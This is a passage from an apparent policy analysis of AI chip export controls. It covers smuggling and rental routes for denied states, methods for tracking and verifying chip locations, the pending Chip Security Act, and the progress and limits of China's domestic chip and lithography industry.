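The last row assumes that the $510 million of servers contained the same mix of chips that Epoch AI estimated for the whole scheme. Even the first case, which is a tiny part of the estimates for China, would have been enough within eight months. A few thousand chips are less than 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate.

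A small state also benefits from needing to succeed only once. Suppose that the authorities stop each attempt with probability $q$, and that the state tries $n$ times. The chance that at least one shipment gets through is

$$P = 1 - q^n$$

If the authorities stop 80% of attempts, a smuggler has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 89% chance in ten. Against China, stopping 80% of attempts would cut the supply of smuggled chips by four-fifths, a great success for a policy meant to keep China behind. The model overstates the smuggler's chances in one respect, because it treats attempts as independent although a failed order can expose the brokers behind it and alert other sellers.

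Smuggling chips would probably be harder for a smaller state than it has been for China. Dozens of dealers sell chips in China because it has hundreds of AI companies to buy them, and the chips travel among an enormous volume of ordinary electronics. A country with two or three data centres would offer dealers little repeat business, and a sudden purchase of servers by one of its companies would stand out. It would also have fewer engineers able to keep the machines running without Nvidia's help.

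Russia is the other well-documented denied state, but its experience is only partly relevant. Gerut cites a Ukrainian government analysis that found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them American, despite tight controls since 2022. Most of the chips going to Russia are cheap parts, sold in enormous numbers, that also go into cars and household goods. They are much harder to control than AI servers costing hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Still, their continued flow shows that a determined government can keep a smuggling network going for years.

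A smaller state's chances of getting chips would also depend on whether China joined the agreement. Under an allied coalition, the state could buy smuggled chips from dealers in China, who would be breaking no Chinese law. Under a US–China coalition, Beijing would have to ban that trade and find the chips that entered the country without any official record, which number several hundred thousand if Epoch AI is right. Dealers who could no longer sell to Chinese companies might try to sell to states outside the agreement instead.

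Renting chips would be simpler for such a state than smuggling them. It could rent a thousand H100s, enough to reach the limit in about a month, through a company registered in another country. This would be a routine order for a large cloud provider, so the coalition would probably miss it unless its members required providers to identify their customers and report long training runs.

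## What can detect or prevent diversion?

A government that wants to keep AI chips away from a denied state has to follow new chips from the factory to their first owner, confirm that exported chips stay where they should, and find chips that have gone missing. Following new chips is the easiest task because so few factories make them. Finding missing chips is the hardest, and nobody has shown how to do it reliably for small data centres.

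### Following new chips from the factory

A registry would list every AI chip by serial number, with its current owner and location. The record could start when TSMC packages the chip. Each later holder, such as the server builder, distributor, reseller or data centre, would add an entry. If the chip disappeared, investigators could use this chain of custody to see who had it last.

Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking of this kind could already keep new chips under control, provided suppliers also refused transfers to outsiders and halted any fab they couldn't monitor. Tracking would still work if a treaty lowered its training limit, because it follows each chip individually. But thieves would then need to steal fewer chips in transit to exceed the limit.

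The United States has only parts of such a system. Exporters file shipment details electronically before goods leave the country, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can see quantities and declared buyers. Avellar and Grunewald note that these filings show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds today. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from a class of pre-approved foreign data centres, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that requirement to others. A full registry would also have to record resales between foreign companies, which would require their governments to cooperate.

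An owner could report a working chip as broken and then sell it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, owners of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips would discard about 90,000 a year. To prevent false reports, the registry would need to collect failed chips or confirm their destruction.

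Smugglers can also copy a serial number onto another chip. A stronger test uses the secret cryptographic key inside each advanced AI chip. Once switched on, the chip can sign a message with this key. A chip with a copied serial number can't produce the same signature because it doesn't have the original chip's key.

### Checking exported chips

Avellar and Grunewald assess ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate a check "high" if state-backed buyers, shell companies and professional smugglers would all find it hard to evade. They base these ratings on judgement rather than tests. The last column of the table follows from how each check works.

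| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | What the host state could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Access to foreign firms' records |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Inspectors' entry |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup | Installation and video feed |
| Guided video tour | Medium | Relatively invasive | The video call |
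| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Shipment of the chip |
| Delay-based location check | High | Not invasive | The chip's network connection |
| Customer check before a sale | Medium | Not invasive | Access to company registers |
| Audit of customer checks | Medium | Not invasive | Nothing, if the seller is elsewhere |
| Declared use against line of business | Low | Not invasive | Access to company registers |
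| Audit of cloud providers | Medium | Relatively invasive | Nothing, if the provider is elsewhere |

**Documents and customers.** An auditor can pick chips at random and trace each one through licences, invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records. Forged papers can defeat this, so it mainly catches careless sellers. Sellers can also check customers by asking who owns and runs the buying company, where it will install the chips and what it will use them for. They compare the answers with government blacklists and can use commercial software to search corporate filings for hidden owners. This may expose a shell company before it receives any chips, but it can't show what a genuine company does with its chips a year later.

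Auditors could use cloud providers' billing records to calculate how much computing each customer rented. A customer could stay below any reporting threshold by splitting its work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They propose reports twice a year, so a report might arrive months after a customer had finished a forbidden training run and downloaded the model.

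**Visits and samples.** Inspectors who visit a data centre compare the chips' serial numbers with the owner's declared list. They don't have to examine every chip. If 5% of the declared chips are missing, the chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

A sample of 60 works about equally well for an owner with 2,000 chips and one with 200,000, because the chance of detecting missing chips depends on the share that is missing. The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the sample, that the owner can't move chips around before they look, and that they can recognise a fake. Dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case break the last assumption. If fakes fooled inspectors half the time, the chance of detection would fall to 78%. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test that machines work, examine labels for tampering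 and verify the identity of whoever shows them around.

Sampling is much less useful for enforcing a low treaty limit. If 100 chips were missing from a fleet of 100,000, a sample of 60 would have only a 6% chance of including one of them. Inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips to raise the chance to 95%.

On-site visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and for sites where another check had found something odd. A cheaper method is the random return request. BIS would name particular chips, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. This should not disrupt a large data centre much, since a fleet of 13,000 chips loses about 60 a year anyway at the replacement rate above. Meeting the deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. Someone could still fly a single chip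 in from China within two days, which is one reason Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier. They suggest starting with a few high-risk locations, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

Video inspections also avoid travel. The auditor can use fixed cameras, each within view of another, or direct an employee who walks through the building with a camera. AI can now generate convincing fake video in real time. To make faking harder, the auditor would give unexpected instructions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code.

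### Locating a chip by its reply time

In a delay-based check, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply, and the landmark measures the time for the round trip. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance is

$$\frac{200\ \text{km/ms} \times 10\ \text{ms}}{2} = 1{,}000\ \text{km}$$

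If the landmark were in Singapore, this would rule out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. If it were in Hanoi, the reply would have to arrive within a millisecond or two to rule out China, because the border is close.

The test assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's secret key, that the landmark is trustworthy and at its stated location, and that the signal travelled by fibre. Microwaves in air travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, which would raise the limit to 1,500 km. A slow reply proves very little, since a congested network can delay the reply from a chip that is at its declared location.

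The main weakness smugglers can exploit is that honest replies are sometimes slow. The verifier has to accept slow replies or it will keep accusing innocent owners, but this gives a smuggler time to relay messages over a fast private line to a chip in another country. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that each extra millisecond allowed lets the smuggler hide about 100 km of fibre. In their simulation of an ordinary 5G mobile network, honest reply times varied by 39 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of nearly 4,000 km. Avellar and Grunewald's "high" rating therefore seems generous unless landmarks are close to the data centres and the network is very steady.

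Rajaraman and colleagues propose putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so that messages don't pass through the owner's computers. In their simulation, a faster type of 5G service cut the variation in timing to 2.6 milliseconds, and the system rejected every attempt to relay replies from 300 km away. The design would also prevent smuggled chips from working, because each successful check would give the chip a short "lease" to compute, and the chip would stop when the lease expired. But nobody has built this chip, every approved site would need its own 5G cell, and the design would not cover chips already in use.

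Nvidia's approach uses software. Avellar and Grunewald say that a basic version of the delay test has worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own version, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips. Nvidia offered its fleet-management software, Fleet Intelligence, as an option, and Rajaraman and colleagues warn that an operator can disable it. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software for customers outside the United States that are "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. An operator that removed the software would then presumably risk losing its supply of chips.

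A location check only works on a chip that is running and connected, so it can't find one in a box or a warehouse. This is a serious gap, because many alleged diversions involved servers that were shipped onward before anyone installed them. A registry would help by identifying chips that warrant an inspection because they left the factory months ago and have never replied to a landmark server.

### Money and law

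Avellar and Grunewald call BIS's budget relatively small and its technology outdated. They doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the agency for the 2027 financial year would be enough. They therefore favour checks that need few extra government staff. Exporters would do some of the work and independent auditors would do more, although the United States has no system for accrediting these auditors yet. An auditor paid by the exporter would have a reason to be lenient, so BIS would still need enough staff to recheck some results.

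The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By July, it was expected to join the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it and related measures to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. The act was not yet law in early December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The act could still be removed from the bill, since Nvidia successfully lobbied against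 a different chip measure in the previous year's version.

The Chip Security Act might not lead to location tracking. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* lists several acceptable mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits", company certifications and location checks by landmark server. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that any one of the mechanisms would be enough under the version the House committee passed. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, which would let owners prepare for them. The Commerce Department's regulations could fix this by requiring audits at short notice.

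### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review, which got no response from Nvidia. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least basic tracking is feasible, but it doesn't show whether the tracking would withstand a well-funded smuggler.

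One objection to tracking is that it adds code and secret keys to every chip, which could give hackers a way in. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping that code separate from the rest of the chip. A simple location check cannot switch the chip off, but the leases that Rajaraman and colleagues propose can. A foreign government could reasonably fear that Washington would use them in a dispute. Honest customers would also have reason to worry about the earlier design that the leases build on, because it could permanently disable a chip after one failed check. Under the leases, a chip resumes as soon as it passes the next check.

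No tracking hardware is likely to withstand every attack by a state that has the chip in its own laboratory. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave evidence, as in nuclear inspections. This works only if an inspector can later examine the chip.

Privacy is less of a problem for location checks than for audits of cloud providers, because a reply time shows a chip's rough position but not what it is computing. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, says such checks would not enable government surveillance. Some checks on chip use can also reveal very little. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes one in which auditors send puzzles to random chips and learn only whether each chip is busy. A complete registry is more sensitive because it would show how much AI capacity a country has and where it is. Since the draft treaty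 allows attacks on data centres, governments might hesitate to give a foreign agency that information.

The location system itself would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Across a million chips, the higher running cost is $12.50 per chip a year, compared with about $30,000 to buy an H100. Inspections and embassy storerooms would cost far more.

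Some industry groups fear that foreign customers will avoid chips that report their location to an American company. The CAIS Action Fund replies that without tracking, BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which increase demand for Chinese chips, and more exports, which bring more smuggling. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a June 2026 news report, describes a letter in which companies also dispute that the act would hurt sales. The American licence rules of November 2026 strengthened this reply, since a Malaysian cloud company might prefer a tracked chip to a long wait for a licence, though it might also prefer an untracked Huawei chip if Huawei had enough to sell.

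### Finding chips that are already lost

Most checks on exported chips start from a list of the chips the owner is supposed to have. International inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme partly because they relied on checking declared sites. Finding undeclared chips takes other evidence, such as sales records, satellite images, electricity use and informants.

Sales records can identify who owns most AI chips. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million held by a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, expect that investigators could trace many of these chips too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on how many chips a hidden data centre could contain,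 though most of them are probably in ordinary commercial use.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. In a separate project covering only large sites, Epoch AI matched 15% of the chips to particular buildings. Intelligence agencies could surely do better, though public sources don't show by how much.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site this large needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. The 10-megawatt figure is rough because it comes from a single image-recognition project, which missed only four sites, all below that size. An owner who hid the cooling equipment might conceal a larger site,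 and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Satellites are therefore poorly suited to enforcing the draft treaty's limit, which a hundred H100s could exceed within a year.

Electricity records have a similar weakness, because cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and many factories draw steady power day and night, just as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to investigate each one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, along with millions of other businesses that use as much power. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring wrongly flags other work as AI training.

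Informants may be the best way to find a small site, because people have to buy, install and maintain the chips. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Rewards would probably work best in transit countries, where a warehouse worker can talk to American officials fairly safely. An engineer in a state-run laboratory would take a much greater risk, and a small laboratory has few engineers who could talk.

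### Which checks need the host state's consent?

Suppliers can check their own customers, export papers and cloud companies, and watch by satellite, without asking the state they are trying to keep chips from. Other methods need that state's cooperation, because aircraft need permission to enter its airspace, electricity records have to come from its utilities, and inspectors need visas. Its government could also block random returns and location checks, which seem less intrusive, by forbidding companies to ship chips to an embassy or ordering them to disconnect from the foreign landmarks used to check location.

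The need for governments' permission to inspect is a smaller obstacle to preventing diversion than it seems, because most of the checks would take place in transit countries. Their governments have a reason to admit inspectors, since suppliers could stop shipments if they refused. The same threat gives a non-party state a reason to admit inspectors if it still receives some chips under inspection.

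Location verification doesn't work on a state that suppliers have already cut off. If chips smuggled into that state never replied to the landmark servers used to locate them, a registry could show that they were missing but not where they were, and the suppliers would have no further sales to withhold.

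## Can a denied state build its own AI chip industry?

A state that makes its own AI chips does not need smugglers or foreign sellers. China has come closer to this than any other denied state. By late 2026 its companies were making AI chips in large numbers, but on imported machines, and many of the chips contained imported memory.

### Printing fine patterns without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes most of the logic dies for Huawei's newest AI chips. Its most advanced process in mass production is N+3, the third generation of its 7-nanometre technology. (Such names no longer match any measurement on the chip.) Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor and found that N+3 has 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that uses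 some EUV. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use a TSMC process with about 224 million, according to Epoch AI. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts China's logic fabrication three to five years behind TSMC's.

The best DUV machines can print lines that repeat about every 86 nanometres, twice the half-pitch of 43. The finest wires in N+3 repeat every 32.5 nanometres. SMIC closes the gap with a method called self-aligned patterning:

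1. A DUV machine prints a row of widely spaced temporary lines.
2. The fab coats the lines with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on their sides.
3. It removes the original lines. Two thin walls of film remain for each one, so there are now twice as many lines at half the spacing.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 on the new lines, which halves the spacing again.
5. Further exposures cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

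Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes the fins of its transistors, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current, using temporary lines 128 nanometres apart. Halving that spacing twice brings it to 32 nanometres. An EUV machine could in principle print lines that close together in one exposure.

Every extra step can spoil some of the dies. If the extra patterning added 100 steps and each one ruined one die in a thousand, $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, of the dies would survive. A layer that needs three exposures also occupies a lithography machine three times as long as a layer that needs one, so SMIC needs more DUV machines per wafer than a fab that has EUV.

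SMIC doesn't publish its yields. SemiAnalysis calls them poor, especially for dies as large as Huawei's. A standard approximation shows why size matters:

$$\text{yield} \approx e^{-DA}$$

Here $D$ is the number of defects per square centimetre and $A$ the area of the die. The two dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C measure about 665 square millimetres each, and those in its successor, the Ascend 950, about 400. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies and 45% of the smaller ones would work. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank its dies so that more of them would work, although this leaves each chip less room for arithmetic circuits.

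Poor yields make AI chips expensive but not necessarily scarce. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and that making millions of Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 of them. The government can also decide who gets the capacity. American Affairs reports that SMIC has faced pressure to stretch its foreign equipment to the limit to make Huawei's most advanced designs. Ahmad and Wagner say the government has directed SMIC to license its processes to another foundry, Hua Hong, which makes sanctions on SMIC alone less effective.

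Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which entered production in 2020, but would take longer to develop than N+3 and leave less margin for error. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, which it calls LogicFolding, and says this will match TSMC's 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. This comparison overstates Huawei's progress because it counts the transistors in every layer. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that, by the same measure, a 2026 AMD chip is already more than 50% denser than Huawei's 2031 target.

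### How much computing power does Huawei produce?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026 (1.5 million against 5.9 million), but that Nvidia's chips will have 26 times as much total computing power (23 million H100-equivalents against 880,000). The average Nvidia chip is equivalent to 3.9 H100s, and the average Huawei chip to 0.6. Huawei's Ascend 950 does 8-bit arithmetic at half the speed of the H100, which came out four years earlier. Huawei makes up for some of this by linking more chips together, but its software is less mature, so the gap in useful work is probably wider than the gap in computing power.

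Memory limits Huawei's output more than logic does. The next table breaks down Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 by the memory in each chip. The last column counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100 and assigns the rest of the total to the 910C.

| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stored or smuggled | 345,000 |
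| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

On these figures, chips with foreign memory provide 44% of Huawei's computing power for the year. Without them, Huawei's total would be about 495,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's. The 950PR would provide three-quarters of Huawei's remaining computing power, and its slow memory suits it to the first stage of running a model, when the chip processes the user's input.

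Huawei will soon have less foreign memory, since Epoch AI expects it to use up its stockpile in 2026. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, is three to four years behind the world's best, according to CEIAS, but it is growing fast. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.8 billion, seven times the figure a year earlier, according to Zhang (2026), *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, in China's state-owned Global Times. High prices for ordinary memory account for part of that growth. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia to get much more computing out of each gigabyte by then, and if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's.

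Forecasts of this kind have been too low before. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Its estimate that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips was nearly right, but Huawei also designed a chip that doesn't use HBM and made its stockpile of foreign HBM last longer than SemiAnalysis expected. A denied state can change its products to suit the parts it has, though this usually reduces performance.

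Huawei also expects its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in early 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to Ma (2026) in *China's chip push gains momentum*. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, a target that depends on SMIC's yields, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*.

### How much of this is foreign help?

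TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020 but unknowingly kept making its dies. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered dies that were found in Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024 after the discovery. Sophgo has denied dealing with Huawei. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. All the Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 needed only about two million dies, some of which SMIC made. A single undetected customer therefore provided enough dies for two years of production and gave SMIC time to improve.

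SMIC's production also depends on foreign machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines that Chinese firms bought from ASML before restrictions took effect. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Many of these purchases were legal. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* says Chinese companies aggressively bought advanced DUV machines, which the rules barred only certain firms from receiving.

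Other sales allegedly broke the law. In February 2026 Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, agreed to pay about $252 million to settle charges that it had shipped ion implanters to SMIC without licences. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied built them partly in Massachusetts, finished them at its South Korean subsidiary and sent them to SMIC in 2021 and 2022, after the US government had blacklisted the foundry. The penalty was twice the shipments' value of about $126 million, but it came at least three years after the last shipment, and SMIC could have made many chips with the machines in that time.

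China is a large state that bought foreign tools for two decades and had several years' warning that sales might end, so its output in 2026 is poor evidence of what a state can do without suppliers.

### Can China replace the foreign machines?

Chinese toolmakers have made the most progress outside lithography. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that domestic tools made up 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. The share was over 40% for etching and for depositing thin films, 25% for measurement, and 18% for lithography. Most of the domestic lithography machines went to packaging plants and to fabs that make older kinds of chips.

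In July 2026 China took a first step towards making its own advanced DUV machines. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, delivered five immersion machines, which print through a film of water to get finer patterns (DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026)). It plans to build about 20 in 2027, while ASML supplies about 130 in a typical year. A source in Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* says the machine needs more testing and remains far from matching ASML's. The machine also contains critical parts from Japan, so Japanese export controls could still delay it. But once the machines work reliably, they will weaken the threat to stop servicing the ASML machines China already owns.

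China's EUV effort is at a much earlier stage. Engineers in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025 using parts from older ASML machines and second-hand markets. AI Futures Project quotes sources on the project who say former ASML employees were essential to the work. The prototype produces EUV light, but as of August 2026 it had not printed a wafer. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

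Other Chinese teams are working on stronger light sources. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt source, which is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). A university group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, and ASML's production machines deliver about 600. A machine with a 15-watt source would take 40 times as long as ASML's to expose a wafer to the same amount of light.

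Forecasts for mass production differ by years:

| Forecast | Immersion DUV in volume | EUV in volume |
|---|---|---|
| UBS, September 2026 | 2028–31 | Not before about 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Mid-2030s | Late 2030s |

TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports the UBS forecast, which relies partly on a surge in Chinese patents. AI Futures Project based its dates on how long ASML took. For EUV, it compares the Shenzhen prototype to the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, and adding that gap to 2025 gives 2037–39. For DUV, AI Futures Project set a stricter test than UBS by requiring the machines to make 7-nanometre chips on a large commercial scale.

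AI Futures Project had only ASML's case to extrapolate from. China could go faster by skipping dead ends, such as xenon, which ASML tried before settling on tin droplets. AI may also speed up the research, though AI Futures Project is very uncertain how much. But ASML could rely on suppliers like Zeiss that already led the world, and China's suppliers are much weaker. Chinese firms provide less than 1% of the light-sensitive resists that China uses even for the more advanced DUV processes.

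When China can make its own immersion DUV machines probably matters more to a coalition than when it can make EUV machines. Immersion DUV is good enough to make China's current AI chips, so a domestic supply would let China build as many fabs as it could afford.

### Does denial speed up domestic industry?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the American controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had given Chinese companies the determination and government support to develop faster. On this view, the United States should sell China good chips so that Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's software and Huawei has fewer customers funding its research. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) makes the related criticism that Beijing learned from the changing American rules that it couldn't rely on American suppliers.

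China sought self-sufficiency in chips long before the controls. AI Futures Project traces China's lithography programme to 2002, when the state backed a new company, SMEE, to build DUV machines. The government started a second effort in 2008, and its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 set the goal of making EUV machines.

The United States approved exports of H200 chips in January 2026, but Chinese companies had bought none by mid-May because their government objected, according to Brookings. Tang and Tran conclude that the H200 policy doesn't appear to have changed China's plans.

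Brookings's comparison with bank cards counts against its own criticism. In the early 2000s China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payments market so that a Chinese network, UnionPay, could grow. No foreign government was withholding card services from China then. Beijing was willing to accept worse service for years to build a national champion, and it might well have done the same with AI chips without any export controls.

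Huang's argument is stronger, though, on whether the policy succeeds. For two decades China's lithography policy achieved little because Chinese fabs could buy better machines from ASML. SMEE built a prototype 90-nanometre machine in 2011 and has sold hardly any since. The controls of October 2022 gave chipmakers a reason to try domestic tools. The memory maker YMTC used to buy about half of its equipment from American firms, and TrendForce reports that it is now moving to fabs with mostly Chinese tools.

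Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until 2020. According to SemiAnalysis, it bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei probably wouldn't have done this if TSMC had still been making its chips.

The size of the effect is impossible to know, because no one can observe how China's chip industry would have grown without the controls. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 controls, so Chinese demand for AI chips would have soared anyway. China also came to lead the world in solar panels and electric cars without anyone denying it the technology. Some of the growth since 2022 came from state funding and from a rule that new fabs must buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, and Beijing might have adopted both policies without the controls.

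China's response to H200 sales doesn't settle the question either, because China kept its policy after years of restrictions, when it had good reason to expect more restrictions. Without controls, China might have trusted Nvidia and invested less.

Comparing types of tool gives a little more evidence. Suppliers have withheld EUV machines almost completely since 2019, yet lithography has the lowest domestic share of the types listed above. If denial were the main cause of progress, lithography should have gained more. A tool's technical difficulty seems to matter more than how strictly suppliers withhold it.

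Even if denial did speed up Chinese chipmaking, it has left China with less computing power so far. If, without controls, Huawei had made no AI chips and China had bought a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, China would have received 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what Huawei is producing. Denial could still do harm later if it creates an industry that no supplier can cut off.

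Huang's argument is also a much better case for selling chips than for selling tools. A state that buys finished chips has less reason to make its own, but buying DUV machines gives it the means to make them. A coalition worried about speeding up the buyer's chip industry could therefore rent or sell it some chips under supervision and still refuse to sell it tools.

### States without China's advantages

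Smaller states that have been denied chips have not built advanced chip industries. Russia's most advanced commercial fab, run by Mikron near Moscow, makes chips at about 90 nanometres, which leading foundries reached in the early 2000s. Russian companies had designed more advanced processors, but TSMC manufactured them and stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 a Russian research centre announced a domestic lithography machine for 350-nanometre chips, which were standard in the mid-1990s. Iran has faced sanctions for much longer than China and has no known fab that could make AI chips.

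Russia and Iran are the closest available comparisons to China, and they suggest that denial speeds up a chip industry only where one could plausibly exist. China had SMIC, a huge electronics sector and hundreds of companies that wanted AI chips. A new chipmaker needs customers who will pay for its early, expensive output, and neither Russia nor Iran has many. They also lack the money for a leading-edge fab, which costs around $20 billion.

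The Gulf states can afford to build a chip industry but do not have one. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala owns most of GlobalFoundries, one of the world's larger foundries. But the company's fabs are in the United States, Germany and Singapore, whose governments control what the fabs export, and GlobalFoundries gave up developing a 7-nanometre process in 2018 because of the cost. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would have to import both the engineers and the tools for their own fabs.

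India probably has the best long-term prospects of the four. It has a large home market and many of the world's chip designers, though most of them work for foreign companies. Its government laboratory at Mohali makes 180-nanometre chips. Tata's much larger project at Dholera, with technology from Taiwan's Powerchip, is designed for processes of 28 nanometres and above. Both depend on imported tools, so suppliers could keep India from making more advanced chips for many years.

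A 28-nanometre fab could still matter under a low treaty limit. Google made its first AI chip, the 2015 TPU, with a 28-nanometre process. The chip performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a little under a twentieth of the H100's peak. It could only run models, but a designer could make a training chip with the same process. About 2,200 training chips as fast as the TPU would match a hundred H100s on paper, and a fab could make that many from a few dozen wafers. They would use more power than the H100s and be harder to link. This possibility helps explain why Scher and colleagues set their limit on tool sales at 28 nanometres.

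### Would China supply them?

If an allied coalition restricts chip sales, a small state might get AI chips fastest by buying them from China. Brookings cites the technology writer Timothy B. Lee's warning that countries facing burdensome American rules would turn to Chinese suppliers as Chinese chips improved.

So far China has had few chips to spare for export. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that customers in China accounted for 90.8% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and American customers for 7.8%, which leaves 1.4% for the rest of the world. Chinese AI companies want more chips than Huawei can make, so each chip it exports adds to their shortage. In May 2025 a Malaysian official announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips and withdrew the statement within a day.

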